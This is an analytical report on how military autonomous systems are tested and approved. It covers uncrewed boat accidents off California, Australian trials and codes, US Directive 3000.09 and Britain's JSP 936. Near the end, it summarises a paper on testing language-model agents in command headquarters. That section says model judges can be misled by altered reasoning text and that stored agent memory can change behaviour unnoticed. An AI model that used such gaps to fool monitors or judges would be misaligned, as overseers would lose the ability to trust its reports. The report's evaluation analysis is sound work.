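If both boats are three metres wide, a four-second delay, including the time for the picture to reach the operator and the command to reach the boat, means they scrape past each other at best. At 10 knots each, the boats take 29 seconds to close the same gap, and a remote operator is a much better safeguard. At 30 knots, the boat needs to detect and avoid the danger itself.

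### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor for a US Navy test when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that a preliminary investigation had found that the vessel received "an inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

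The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat by eye as a Corsair, made by Saronic. The boat that hit it appears to be a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), made by BlackSea Technologies. Reuters' sources said a BlackSea boat had also caused the June capsize.

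A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is the fullest public explanation, but it comes from one unnamed source and leaves unclear how much each cause contributed.

The immediate failure in the June accident was the command that started the engine. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy has not confirmed this. Whether a person or a computer sent it matters for deciding who was at fault, but less for preventing a repeat. If the towing crew had physically disconnected the engine's starting circuit, a stray command from either would have had no effect. "The engine must never start under tow" is the kind of negative requirement that Fasano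 and Silva want engineers to write down and enforce separately.

A software fault apparently stopped the first boat in July, but that does not explain why the second kept going. Under the collision rules, other powered vessels must normally keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre. Such a vessel should show special lights or shapes, but most vessels under 12 metres are exempt, which would include the 16-foot GARC. The second boat therefore had to detect the first without these signals, or someone had to stop it. It is not public whether its collision avoidance was switched on or who was supervising it.

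Reaction time may not have been the main difficulty. At 22 knots, the speed at which BlackSea quotes the GARC's range, a boat takes about 27 seconds to cover 300 metres. An attentive supervisor with a working stop command could probably have intervened in that time. An exercise rule that halted every boat as soon as one stalled would have made the response even simpler. This is a guess, because the actual speed and the distance at which anyone noticed the danger are unknown.

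Systems from different suppliers can fail to work together even when each works as its maker intended. Suppose an autonomy program sets a boat's speed to 20 knots and then crashes. The boat's controller might be designed to keep following the last command, while the program's engineers assumed it would stop doing so after a second without messages. Each company could test its own product and miss the fault, because finding it would require connecting the two and deliberately cutting the messages between them. The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft carry the same risk, since their flight and mission software also come from different companies.

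### What the Navy changed

After the June capsize, the Navy stopped work for a safety review and told DefenseScoop that it was adding safety procedures, but did not describe them. No final official finding on either accident appears to be public.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. L3Harris supplied autonomy software that controlled some of the boats. One of its executives told Reuters that the company stood behind the product's safety. The timing suggests that the pause was connected to the accidents, but does not show that the company's software caused them.

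The Navy's purchasing office for uncrewed vessels also came under review because of a series of setbacks, according to Reuters' sources. The Navy had dismissed the office's head before the capsize, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him, so neither accident led to his removal. In April, the office had praised a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats as "a major step forward".

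Congress had approved $1.5 billion for small uncrewed surface vessels, $2.1 billion for medium ones and $174 million for an autonomy test centre, The Maritime Executive reported. The test centre would receive less than 5% of the amount approved for the vessels. That may be enough if the centre can test how different suppliers' software works together, because a fault it finds in one connection could affect every boat that uses that connection.

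The accidents did not keep the boats out of service for long. In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it had sent uncrewed speedboats on patrol during its operations against Iran (Jeans, 2026). *What Are Uncrewed Drone Speedboats?* (Dowerah, 2026) identifies them as GARCs and mentions performance problems in recent tests in the Middle East. In July, American forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, their first use of sea drones in combat. The same month, a GARC took part in sinking the retired USS *Peleliu* off Hawaii (Military Times, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, 2026).

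These operations show that the boats can be militarily useful. They are weaker evidence that the faults of 2025 are gone, because a boat that destroys itself on its target does not have to be towed home safely, and one attacking an old warship set aside for sinking does not have to avoid a vessel that turns unexpectedly across its path.

The next vessels will be larger. *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Navy plans to buy 30 medium uncrewed ships from three suppliers at an average of $40 million each, and that in September it set up a centre to develop ways of fighting with uncrewed platforms. With three suppliers, the Navy will again have to check that hulls, control software and operators' stations work together.

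### Sentinel and the crew who stayed aboard

Australia tested autonomy on a much larger vessel and kept people aboard. In 2022 the shipbuilder Austal took over HMAS *Maitland*, a decommissioned Armidale-class patrol boat, and renamed it *Sentinel*. At 57 metres, it was by far the largest vessel yet operated remotely and autonomously in Australia, according to ASDNews' *Austal Australia Completes Sea Trials for RAN's Patrol Boat* (2024).

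The Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial was a government-funded project in which Austal, the software company Greenroom Robotics and the Royal Australian Navy worked with Australia's research centre for trusted autonomous systems. Austal modified the patrol boat's navigation, communications, electrical and bilge systems and its security cameras. The bilge work matters because water collects at the bottom of any hull, and on an ordinary patrol boat a sailor would notice if it rose. Greenroom added sensors, computers and control software called GAMA.

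The software navigated and controlled the vessel, which is only part of the work of a patrol boat's crew. They also repair engines, fight fires, launch small boats and board other vessels. The aim was to prove the concept of a ship that could sail with or without a crew.

The partners had spent about two years on planning, modifications and testing before the final sea trials off Western Australia in March and April 2024. The trials included remote and autonomous navigation exercises, some of them endurance runs. Baird Maritime's *Royal Australian Navy autonomous patrol boat completes acceptance trials* reports that a few project staff and observers were aboard, with a crew from International Maritime Services who could respond to unexpected behaviour or take over. The project also explored the legal and regulatory requirements for such a vessel, according to Shephard Media's *Austal completes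 autonomy trials with former Royal Australian Navy patrol boat*.

A crew aboard can take control even if the link fails, and can see other vessels without delay. This made *Sentinel* a sensible way to test software that might malfunction. But a crew can also hide weaknesses in the vessel by fixing problems during a trial. If an engineer cleared a blocked fuel filter, an endurance run could continue, whereas an empty vessel might drift until someone reached it. A useful trial log would therefore record every task people performed, including those unrelated to navigation.

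Austal announced that the trials had been successful, and Greenroom's chief technology officer agreed in Defence Connect's *Austal Australia, Greenroom Robotics successfully complete autonomous patrol boat trials for Navy*. Neither company is an independent judge. The partners do not appear to have published how many hours the boat spent under autonomous control, how often the crew intervened, or how close the boat came to another vessel.

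Even if *Sentinel* had sailed for ten days without human intervention, the result would have supported only a modest claim. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the intervention rate at one every 80 hours. At that rate, a three-week patrol would require about six interventions, with no one there to make them.

### The Australian code and its legal standing

The research centre published its maritime code of practice in April 2022 because Australia had no standards specifically for autonomous vessels. Under the code, the developer prepares a concept of operations (what the vessel will do, where, and under whose control), assesses the risks of the design, sets up a safety management system and works out what crew the operation needs, including people ashore. The developer also records how the vessel complies with the collision rules.

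The code is voluntary. According to Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024), in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, it applies to surface vessels under 12 metres that operate at up to 10 knots. *Sentinel* would be far too long, and a GARC travelling at 22 knots would be too fast. These limits restrict the code to the boats that give a remote operator the most time to react, which excludes many of the boats navies most want.

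Stotz and colleagues used it for a 5.85-metre boat that normally travels at 6 knots but can reach 17. They found its worked examples especially helpful for checking compliance with the collision rules. Writing the operating and emergency procedures revealed more risks than the formal analysis of possible failures did. For example, writing down how to recover a disabled boat at night can reveal that it has nowhere to attach a rope.

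The boat's top speed caused some confusion because it implied that the boat needed a certificate of survey, but the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, the civil regulator, advised the company to seek an exemption. Stotz and colleagues also compared the boat's kinetic energy with a stated limit of 100,000 kilojoules. They appear to have squared the speed in knots instead of metres per second. In standard units, their 1,200-kilogram boat has about 16 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 10 knots and 46 at 17. A limit of 100,000 kilojoules would allow a ship of about 7,500 tonnes at 10 knots, so the published unit must be wrong.

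Horne and colleagues report that every autonomous commercial vessel in Australia had so far relied on exemptions, because the law assumes that people are aboard. A developer can get an exemption of up to 14 days for sea trials, after an accredited surveyor confirms that the boat can operate safely, or 90 days for other temporary operations. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) promises to regulate lightly where the risk is low enough.

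Defence vessels do not have to follow the code, though their managers may use it. The vessels come under the Defence Seaworthiness Management System, which normally requires a seaworthiness case, the naval counterpart of an assurance case. An autonomous vessel without one needs a safety case and a statement of how and where Defence will operate and support it. The safety case must show that Defence has eliminated or minimised the risks to people and the environment as far as is reasonably practicable. The vessel must also be on a defence register.

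The boundary between the two systems is uncertain. Civil law applies unless a vessel fits an exception. To count as a defence vessel on military operations, it must be under the command of a member of the armed forces and "manned by seafarers under armed forces discipline". Only a court can settle whether a boat with nobody aboard can be "manned", and none has done so. Horne and colleagues cite legal scholars who think it can, because a commander need not personally direct every decision.

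Seven staff of the defence seaworthiness regulator wrote that analysis, so its conclusion that the regulator's system can handle autonomous vessels is not independent. They do acknowledge that rules written for crewed ships may impose costs out of proportion to the risk. New naval classification rules, which set technical standards for a ship's construction, are to include a division for remote and autonomous systems.

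### Ghost Shark and decisions made before launch

A commander may be able to regain contact with a surface boat, but Ghost Shark, a large autonomous submarine, is meant to operate where contact would be rare and might reveal its position. The company Anduril developed it with the Australian navy and defence scientists. In 2025 Australia signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for vehicles that will carry out surveillance and strikes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the first production vehicle was ready for sea acceptance tests that November, with delivery to the navy planned for January 2026.

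Ghost Shark's safety case does not appear to be public. The table gives some of the decisions that any such vehicle would require before it left port:

| Event out of contact | What people must settle beforehand |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's position becomes uncertain | How large the error may grow before it rises for a satellite fix or turns back |
| A pump or battery fails | Which faults end the mission, and whether to surface, return or rest on the seabed |
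| Another vessel comes close | How much room to leave, and whether to stop, turn or dive |
| A fishing net catches the vehicle | How long to try to break free, and when to call for help |
| An expected message does not arrive | How long the existing orders remain valid |
| The vehicle does not return | When to start searching, and how to make any weapon aboard safe |

The choices affect one another. If the vehicle's navigation error grows by 0.2% of the distance travelled, it could be two kilometres off after 1,000 kilometres. To stay at least two kilometres outside a neighbour's waters, it would then have to keep its estimated position four kilometres away. Surfacing for a satellite fix would reduce the error but make the vehicle easier to find. A false satellite signal could instead increase the error, and Horne and colleagues warn that it might send a vessel the wrong way without setting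 off an alarm.

Orders also go out of date. A vehicle that makes contact every 48 hours could continue its mission for nearly two days after a ceasefire. Commanders could have its permission to attack expire after 12 hours, but then it would be unable to attack for the other 36. Commanders have to choose the time limit themselves rather than leave it to software, because the choice depends on how much they would regret an attack after a ceasefire compared with a missed opportunity during a war.

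Operators can lose an uncrewed vessel. On 20 March 2026 an American-made AEGIR-W attack boat washed ashore on Turkey's Black Sea coast with its warhead still aboard. The Turkish navy towed it about four kilometres out and blew it up. It was the fifth uncontrolled naval drone to reach Turkish shores since September 2025 (Yaylali, 2026, *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*). A timer that disarmed the warhead might have made the boat safer for whoever found it, but the designers would have needed evidence that the timer worked after days in salt water and would not disarm the warhead too early.

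Some of this preparation conflicts with improving the machines quickly. Davis (2025), in *Aligning for advantage*, urges Australia to buy cheaper autonomous systems in larger numbers, alongside complex ones like Ghost Shark, and to update their software within hours. A boat in harbour could receive an update that fast, but a submarine on patrol might not receive it for days. Engineers would also have to repeat the tests of lost contact, failed pumps and expired orders before they sent out the next submarine with the new version.

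## Who approves an autonomous weapon: US Directive 3000.09 and Britain's JSP 936

Ghost Shark may carry weapons into waters where nobody can reach it, so someone has to decide beforehand whether such a machine is allowed to attack. US officials decide this under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), while British officials follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for a weapon.

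A hypothetical loitering munition shows how the two procedures work. It is a small drone with a warhead that circles above an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Its neural network is trained to recognise truck-mounted air-defence radars. In "pick" mode, an operator marks one radar on a screen and the munition attacks it. In "hunt" mode, the operator draws a box on a map and the munition attacks the first radar it recognises inside the box.

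### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A munition ordered to attack "the three radars at this crossroads" would therefore be semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack "any radar of this model in this valley" would be autonomous.

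The distinction is less clear for homing missiles. A missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in range when the seeker switches on. A munition that flew for two minutes towards a chosen radar might qualify. If it circled for an hour first, other targets could move into range, and the seeker would be choosing between them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

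A weapon with both kinds of mode needs senior approval unless its intended use is exempt. There are four exemptions:

- Weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by engaging equipment during sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend uncrewed craft on operations.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

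Hunt mode needs approval because the munition attacks instead of defending. Its makers could avoid the review by removing that mode. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles would probably be exempt, though Hawley traces the loss of two friendly aircraft to it. Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's testing.

### Two reviews

Three officials must approve hunt mode before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research under secretary. The second review asks for results where the first accepted designs and plans:

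| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that equipment, tactics and training allow it |
| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
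| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review also covers the risk to anything that is not a target. For the munition, that includes civilian trucks carrying satellite dishes.

Formal development begins only after the preliminary design, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A company could therefore build and fly a prototype of hunt mode before any of the three officials had looked at it. The officials need something to examine, but by then a good deal of money may depend on their approval.

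If the military need is urgent, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The separate testing requirements and the law of war still apply.

Little is publicly known about how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the original 2012 directive. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or programmes had kept to semi-autonomous designs to avoid one, or the results were secret. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 rewrite, with its flowchart and advisory working group, had made a vague procedure usable without adding major limits.

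### What "appropriate" human judgement means

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who draws the box for hunt mode is exercising some judgement, and the reviewers have to decide whether that is enough.

The choice of box can matter more than the network's accuracy. Suppose the network recognises 95% of radars and mistakes 1% of other trucks for radars. If a box in open country contains four radars and 30 other trucks, on average 3.8 radars and 0.3 other trucks would trigger an attack. If the munition is equally likely to meet any of these first, it would attack the wrong truck about 7% of the time. Over a town with four radars and 1,000 other trucks, it would do so about 72% of the time. Even with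 a network that made a tenth as many false matches, it would attack the wrong truck over the town about 21% of the time.

The commander's information also goes out of date. If the munition arrives 40 minutes after she draws the box, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could have driven into it from 27 kilometres away. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input, though stopping is the only option for a munition that has lost its radio link.

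Leaving "appropriate" undefined can be defended, because the human control a weapon needs depends on where it is used. Limiting the weapon to a set area and time may be enough over empty desert. In a town, even requiring an operator to approve a strike on screen may be too little if the operator has three seconds to look. But without a definition, reviewers have no fixed standard by which to reject a weapon. American air defence had the same difficulty with "positive human control", which Hawley thought nobody had clearly defined.

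The Pentagon publicly promises more human control than the directive requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It also describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April but not published, under which AI could start actions while people monitor it. The revision says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, but the 2023 directive already allows officials to approve either kind of system.

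### When learning makes a new weapon

The directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Engineers must also confirm that they can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. After the initial operational tests, they must test any further change to check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

Some of these rules treat the software as a set of operating states. For the munition, these might be transit, search, track, attack and abort, with a matrix showing which state can follow which. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. This works well for a change such as letting the munition return from abort to search, which alters the matrix. But retraining the network could change which trucks trigger an attack without changing the matrix.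 A manager who looked only at the matrix would see nothing new to test, although the general duty to test changes would still apply.

A weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it. Training the network on more pictures of the same radar in snow might stay within an approval that covered winter, but adding rocket launchers to the target list probably would not. If the enemy began putting dummy radars on ordinary trucks, the weapon might need a new review even though its software had not changed.

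Whether a modified weapon gets senior review depends largely on who decides that the difference is "substantial". The working group advises on the need for review when a service asks, so a programme team that considers its change minor may never ask. A munition that learned during flight would be harder to approve, because its behaviour could still change after officials had approved it. Fixed prohibitions of the kind Fasano and Silva propose could keep it within its operating limits whatever it learned, but could not stop it attacking an ambulance that it failed to recognise.

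### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and required a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 rules are therefore the best available guide to the procedure, but reviewers may now be applying different ones.

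Observers expect the update to loosen the rules. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The campaign group EPIC expressed its view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) also lists reliable and controllable AI among the memorandum's aims, and an annual review could also tighten the rules. Congress may add requirements too. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July.

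The organisations that buy and use autonomous weapons have changed more visibly. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, created a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The project, called Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to establish the command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on further guidance in December.

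### The same munition under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence published the main part of JSP 936 in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that is not part of a weapon, whereas the American directive covers only weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms.

Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, who monitors whether its projects follow the policy. The project's manager and the commander who uses the weapon keep their own duties. For an Army munition, these three people would answer for different things, and it would help to write down who could halt the project if the network performed badly.

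The project team assesses ethical risk early and repeats the assessment as the system changes. British policy has five ethical principles for military AI, and each raises a question about hunt mode:

| Principle | Question about the munition |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Who lives or drives near the radars? |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the choice of box? |
| Understanding | Can the operator predict what the network will take for a radar? |
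| Bias and harm mitigation | Did the training pictures show only one country's trucks? |
| Reliability | Does the network still work in rain? |

A higher risk rating sends the decision to a more senior level, which can include ministers for the gravest risks. This focuses scrutiny on the most dangerous systems, but it depends on an accurate rating. If the team underestimates the risk of hunt mode, fewer senior people will review it. The American directive partly avoids this weakness because the type of weapon determines who reviews it.

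Britain opposes weapons that lack "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. The munition would also need a legal review and permission to fly, under separate rules.

JSP 936 requires evidence throughout a system's life. For the munition, this would include a record of where the training pictures came from, tests of the network alone and then of the complete weapon, and reports from units after it entered service. Storage is easy to overlook, but a munition that spends eight years in a warehouse will still have the network it was packed with, while the enemy may have bought new radars.

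### Retraining a mine detector in Essex

A British Army trial in 2026 shows why repeated assessment is hard. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes several weeks of tests that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran with 33 Engineer Regiment, a bomb-disposal regiment, at its base in Essex. Soldiers placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions on varied terrain. Small drones sent sensor data to operators, who used AI tools to find and identify the munitions. The team also showed that it could rapidly retrain the models to recognise new threats and work in different surroundings.

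Rapid retraining would be very useful against an enemy who keeps changing his mines. But the government did not publish the detection rate, the number of false alarms or how long retraining took.

Even a perfect score would support only a limited claim. If the drones flew over 60 replicas and the software found all of them, it might still miss up to 5% of mines by the 3/*n* rule. On a route with 20 mines, a 5% miss rate gives a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Bringing that chance below 10% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%, and the software would have to find roughly 570 mines in a row to support that rate.

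Retraining the model restarts that count. Evidence about the drone's flight, camera and radio should remain valid, provided that the new model runs on the same computer without overloading it. The operators also keep their flying skills, but what they learned about when to trust the software may no longer apply. A soldier who has learned that the old model misses mines in long grass will check long grass carefully, but the new model may miss them on gravel.

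The replica minefield remains useful only if the engineers keep pictures of it out of the training data, because a model trained on them could score well by recognising the field. The testers should move the replicas and include every older type of mine as well as the new one. They would also need real mines at some stage, since a clean replica may look quite different from a mine that has spent two winters in mud.

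The American directive would not cover this drone because it is unarmed. JSP 936 does cover it, which is sensible because a missed mine can kill a soldier who relies on the drone's results.

### Eight drones in a swarm

The Army has also experimented with a swarm, a group of drones that one operator can command together. According to Dstl, Saab-owned BlueBear and an industry team led by Applied Intuition tested designs in realistic conditions. The resulting test bed has eight uncrewed aircraft, and the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it by September 2026. It plans more experiments in 2026 and 2027, partly to guide what it buys. One intended use is reconnaissance.

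Testing one aircraft doesn't show how a group behaves. Eight aircraft form 28 pairs and, if any of them may drop out, 255 possible groups with at least one still flying. A swarm of 20 would have 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Changing the software on one of the eight aircraft affects the seven pairs it belongs to, while updating the whole swarm affects all 28.

Dstl wants an open architecture that lets the swarm adapt quickly. Evidence about an airframe or battery should remain valid through many software updates, but a test showing that eight drones can divide up a search without leaving a gap applies only to the software they used. If the Army later armed the swarm, a new ethical risk assessment would be needed even if the code for flying together hadn't changed.

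Such decisions will probably become more common. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that the government's four-year investment plan includes £5 billion for military drones and more than £5 billion for military AI.

### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. Congress created this office in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge their results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards, approves operational test plans for the largest weapons programmes, specifies what data a programme must collect after the initial tests, and evaluates whether testing was rigorous enough.

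In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that so small a staff might be unable to oversee important programmes. The services still do the testing, so supporters of the cut could argue that it does not mean fewer trials. It does leave fewer people to check the results, and a service that has spent ten years on a weapon has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. While running this office, J. Michael Gilmore concluded that Patriot crews needed more expertise than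 the Army's own standard provided.

No public study appears to show what the smaller office has missed, and one would be difficult to do because a fault that nobody tested for goes unnoticed until it causes an accident. Changes in who does the testing are easier to see. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the new portfolio manager's office as responsible for developmental testing. A joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's defence bill would give a proposed robotic systems command its own authority over operational tests, although that provision may not become law.

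These arrangements put testers close to users, who will quickly notice problems such as a screen that is unreadable in sunlight. They also make the same task force responsible for deploying weapons and for judging whether they work. That makes an outside overseer more valuable, at a time when the existing one has lost half its staff.

Britain's swarm has a milder version of the same problem. Dstl built it partly on more than a decade of its own research and also delivered the demonstrations. The Army's trials group now flies the swarm, which adds an assessment by the people who would have to use it.

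### What the American guidance asks for

The Pentagon gives testers of AI-enabled systems more detailed guidance than the directive contains, in the 2024 manual on operational tests and a guidebook on developmental testing. Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift* describes the guidebook's advice on how AI affects the planning, running and analysis of tests. The guidebook's main practical advice is to test repeatedly and to continue after fielding, because traditional test designs may not work.

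According to the article, companies must now prove that their systems will work "without question, in every scenario". Nobody could meet that requirement, as Scott Sanders of Forterra, which makes software for driverless military vehicles, concedes there. A guidebook also only recommends practices. Another executive says Pentagon staff increasingly observe or conduct the evaluations themselves. That would be good evidence that the evaluations are independent, but the interviewees work for companies with products to sell, and none gives a failure rate.

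Newer rules on software may help testers. From September 2026, people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams using AI must also record the models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A similar record for the munition's network would let a tester check whether the network had trained on the test pictures.

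### Language-model agents in a headquarters

The 2024 manual does not cover generative AI, but in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence in such agents current testing methods could justify. The agents it considers are language models with memory, access to tools such as databases, and software that lets them carry out a task over many steps.

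Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents. The main difficulty is using test results to justify claims about use, so a team could complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

One assumption is that testers can divide situations into classes and try an example from each. In one invented scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and a unit that is protecting the main attacking force. The second move would leave that force exposed an hour before the attack. A tester might class both moves as unit transfers and examine only the first.

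Another assumption is that old evidence remains valid until someone changes the system. An agent that keeps a picture of ships at sea may pass its own guesses to the next watch along with its observations. Its stored memory then affects what it does, but because the software version is the same, configuration records would show no change and nothing would prompt a new test. This is a harder form of the retraining problem, because the engineers in Essex at least knew when they had produced a new model.

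Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes all 20 correctly only 82% of the time. In practice, an early mistake may make later ones more likely. When several agents work together, their plans can also conflict. A supply plan, a strike plan and a reconnaissance plan might each be sound but assume that the same troops are in different places.

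Testers could use another language model to judge the agent's work, but that model would need testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges more suitable for exploration and sorting than for certification.

Human approval is also hard to interpret, since officers may approve more of an agent's proposals because it has improved or because they have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording what officers reject and why. They leave the question of how to measure human supervision to later research, which is a large omission because militaries defend these systems by pointing to the person in charge.

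The paper proposes making narrower claims. For example, a team might show that an agent can recommend supply routes in one region. The team might check each step as well as the final answer, block forbidden actions before they happen, and measure how much the agent's plans vary between runs. Evidence would expire after a set time or a specified change, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining risk. The proposals are sensible, but the paper reviews existing methods and includes no trial of a military agent. It shows where the reasoning is weak but not how often real agents would fail.

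Directive 3000.09 may not apply to an agent that ranks targets, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Yet such an agent can influence an attack even if a person fires every weapon. JSP 936 has an advantage here because it covers military AI whether or not it is part of a weapon.

### Speed against independent evidence

Hegseth argues for moving faster because war is changing more quickly than the process that supports it. This is a serious argument in Ukraine, where cheap drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. A weapon that has passed every test may still be useless if the enemy changes its radars before the weapon arrives.

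Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones turns this argument into rules. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, accept relevant test results from other organisations, and grant interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Anyone who refuses a request must explain why in writing. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected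 version of the memorandum in November.

Counting delay as a risk is right in principle. Suppose a base suffers two drone attacks a month, each of which kills one person, and a new defence would stop 60% of them. Testing it for two more months would lead to 2.4 more deaths on average. If there is a 10% chance that the tests would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, they would save one life on average, too few to justify the delay. With a 50% chance, they would save five, and the delay would be justified. But officials often have to estimate that chance before anyone has tested the system properly, and the people who built it are likely to give the lowest estimate.

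Reusing earlier results is reasonable for a radio or a battery. For a retrained network, it matters whether retraining counts as a "material change". If officials treat retraining as routine, they could accept a safety review of a network that the weapon no longer uses.

The case for speed is weaker for the loitering munition than for the base's defences. Soldiers at the base benefit from a quick decision and bear much of the risk of a fault. A quick decision on hunt mode also benefits soldiers, but the people in the other trucks may die.

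The leaders of Project Agincourt, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want competitions, exercises and combat to determine which systems survive. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Combat is the most realistic test of whether a weapon can withstand jamming or hit a moving target, but it is much worse at revealing whether the weapon hit the wrong target. If a munition destroys a civilian lorry behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to examine the wreck, and the crew may record the lorry as a radar.

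Independent testers can set up cases that are hard to observe in combat, such as a lorry with a satellite dish beside a real radar. A small permanent team could check each new network in a day against a secret set of pictures, so every update need not take months. Test flights against decoys and jamming would take longer. Until they finished, an interim approval could limit hunt mode to open country and expire when the network is next retrained.
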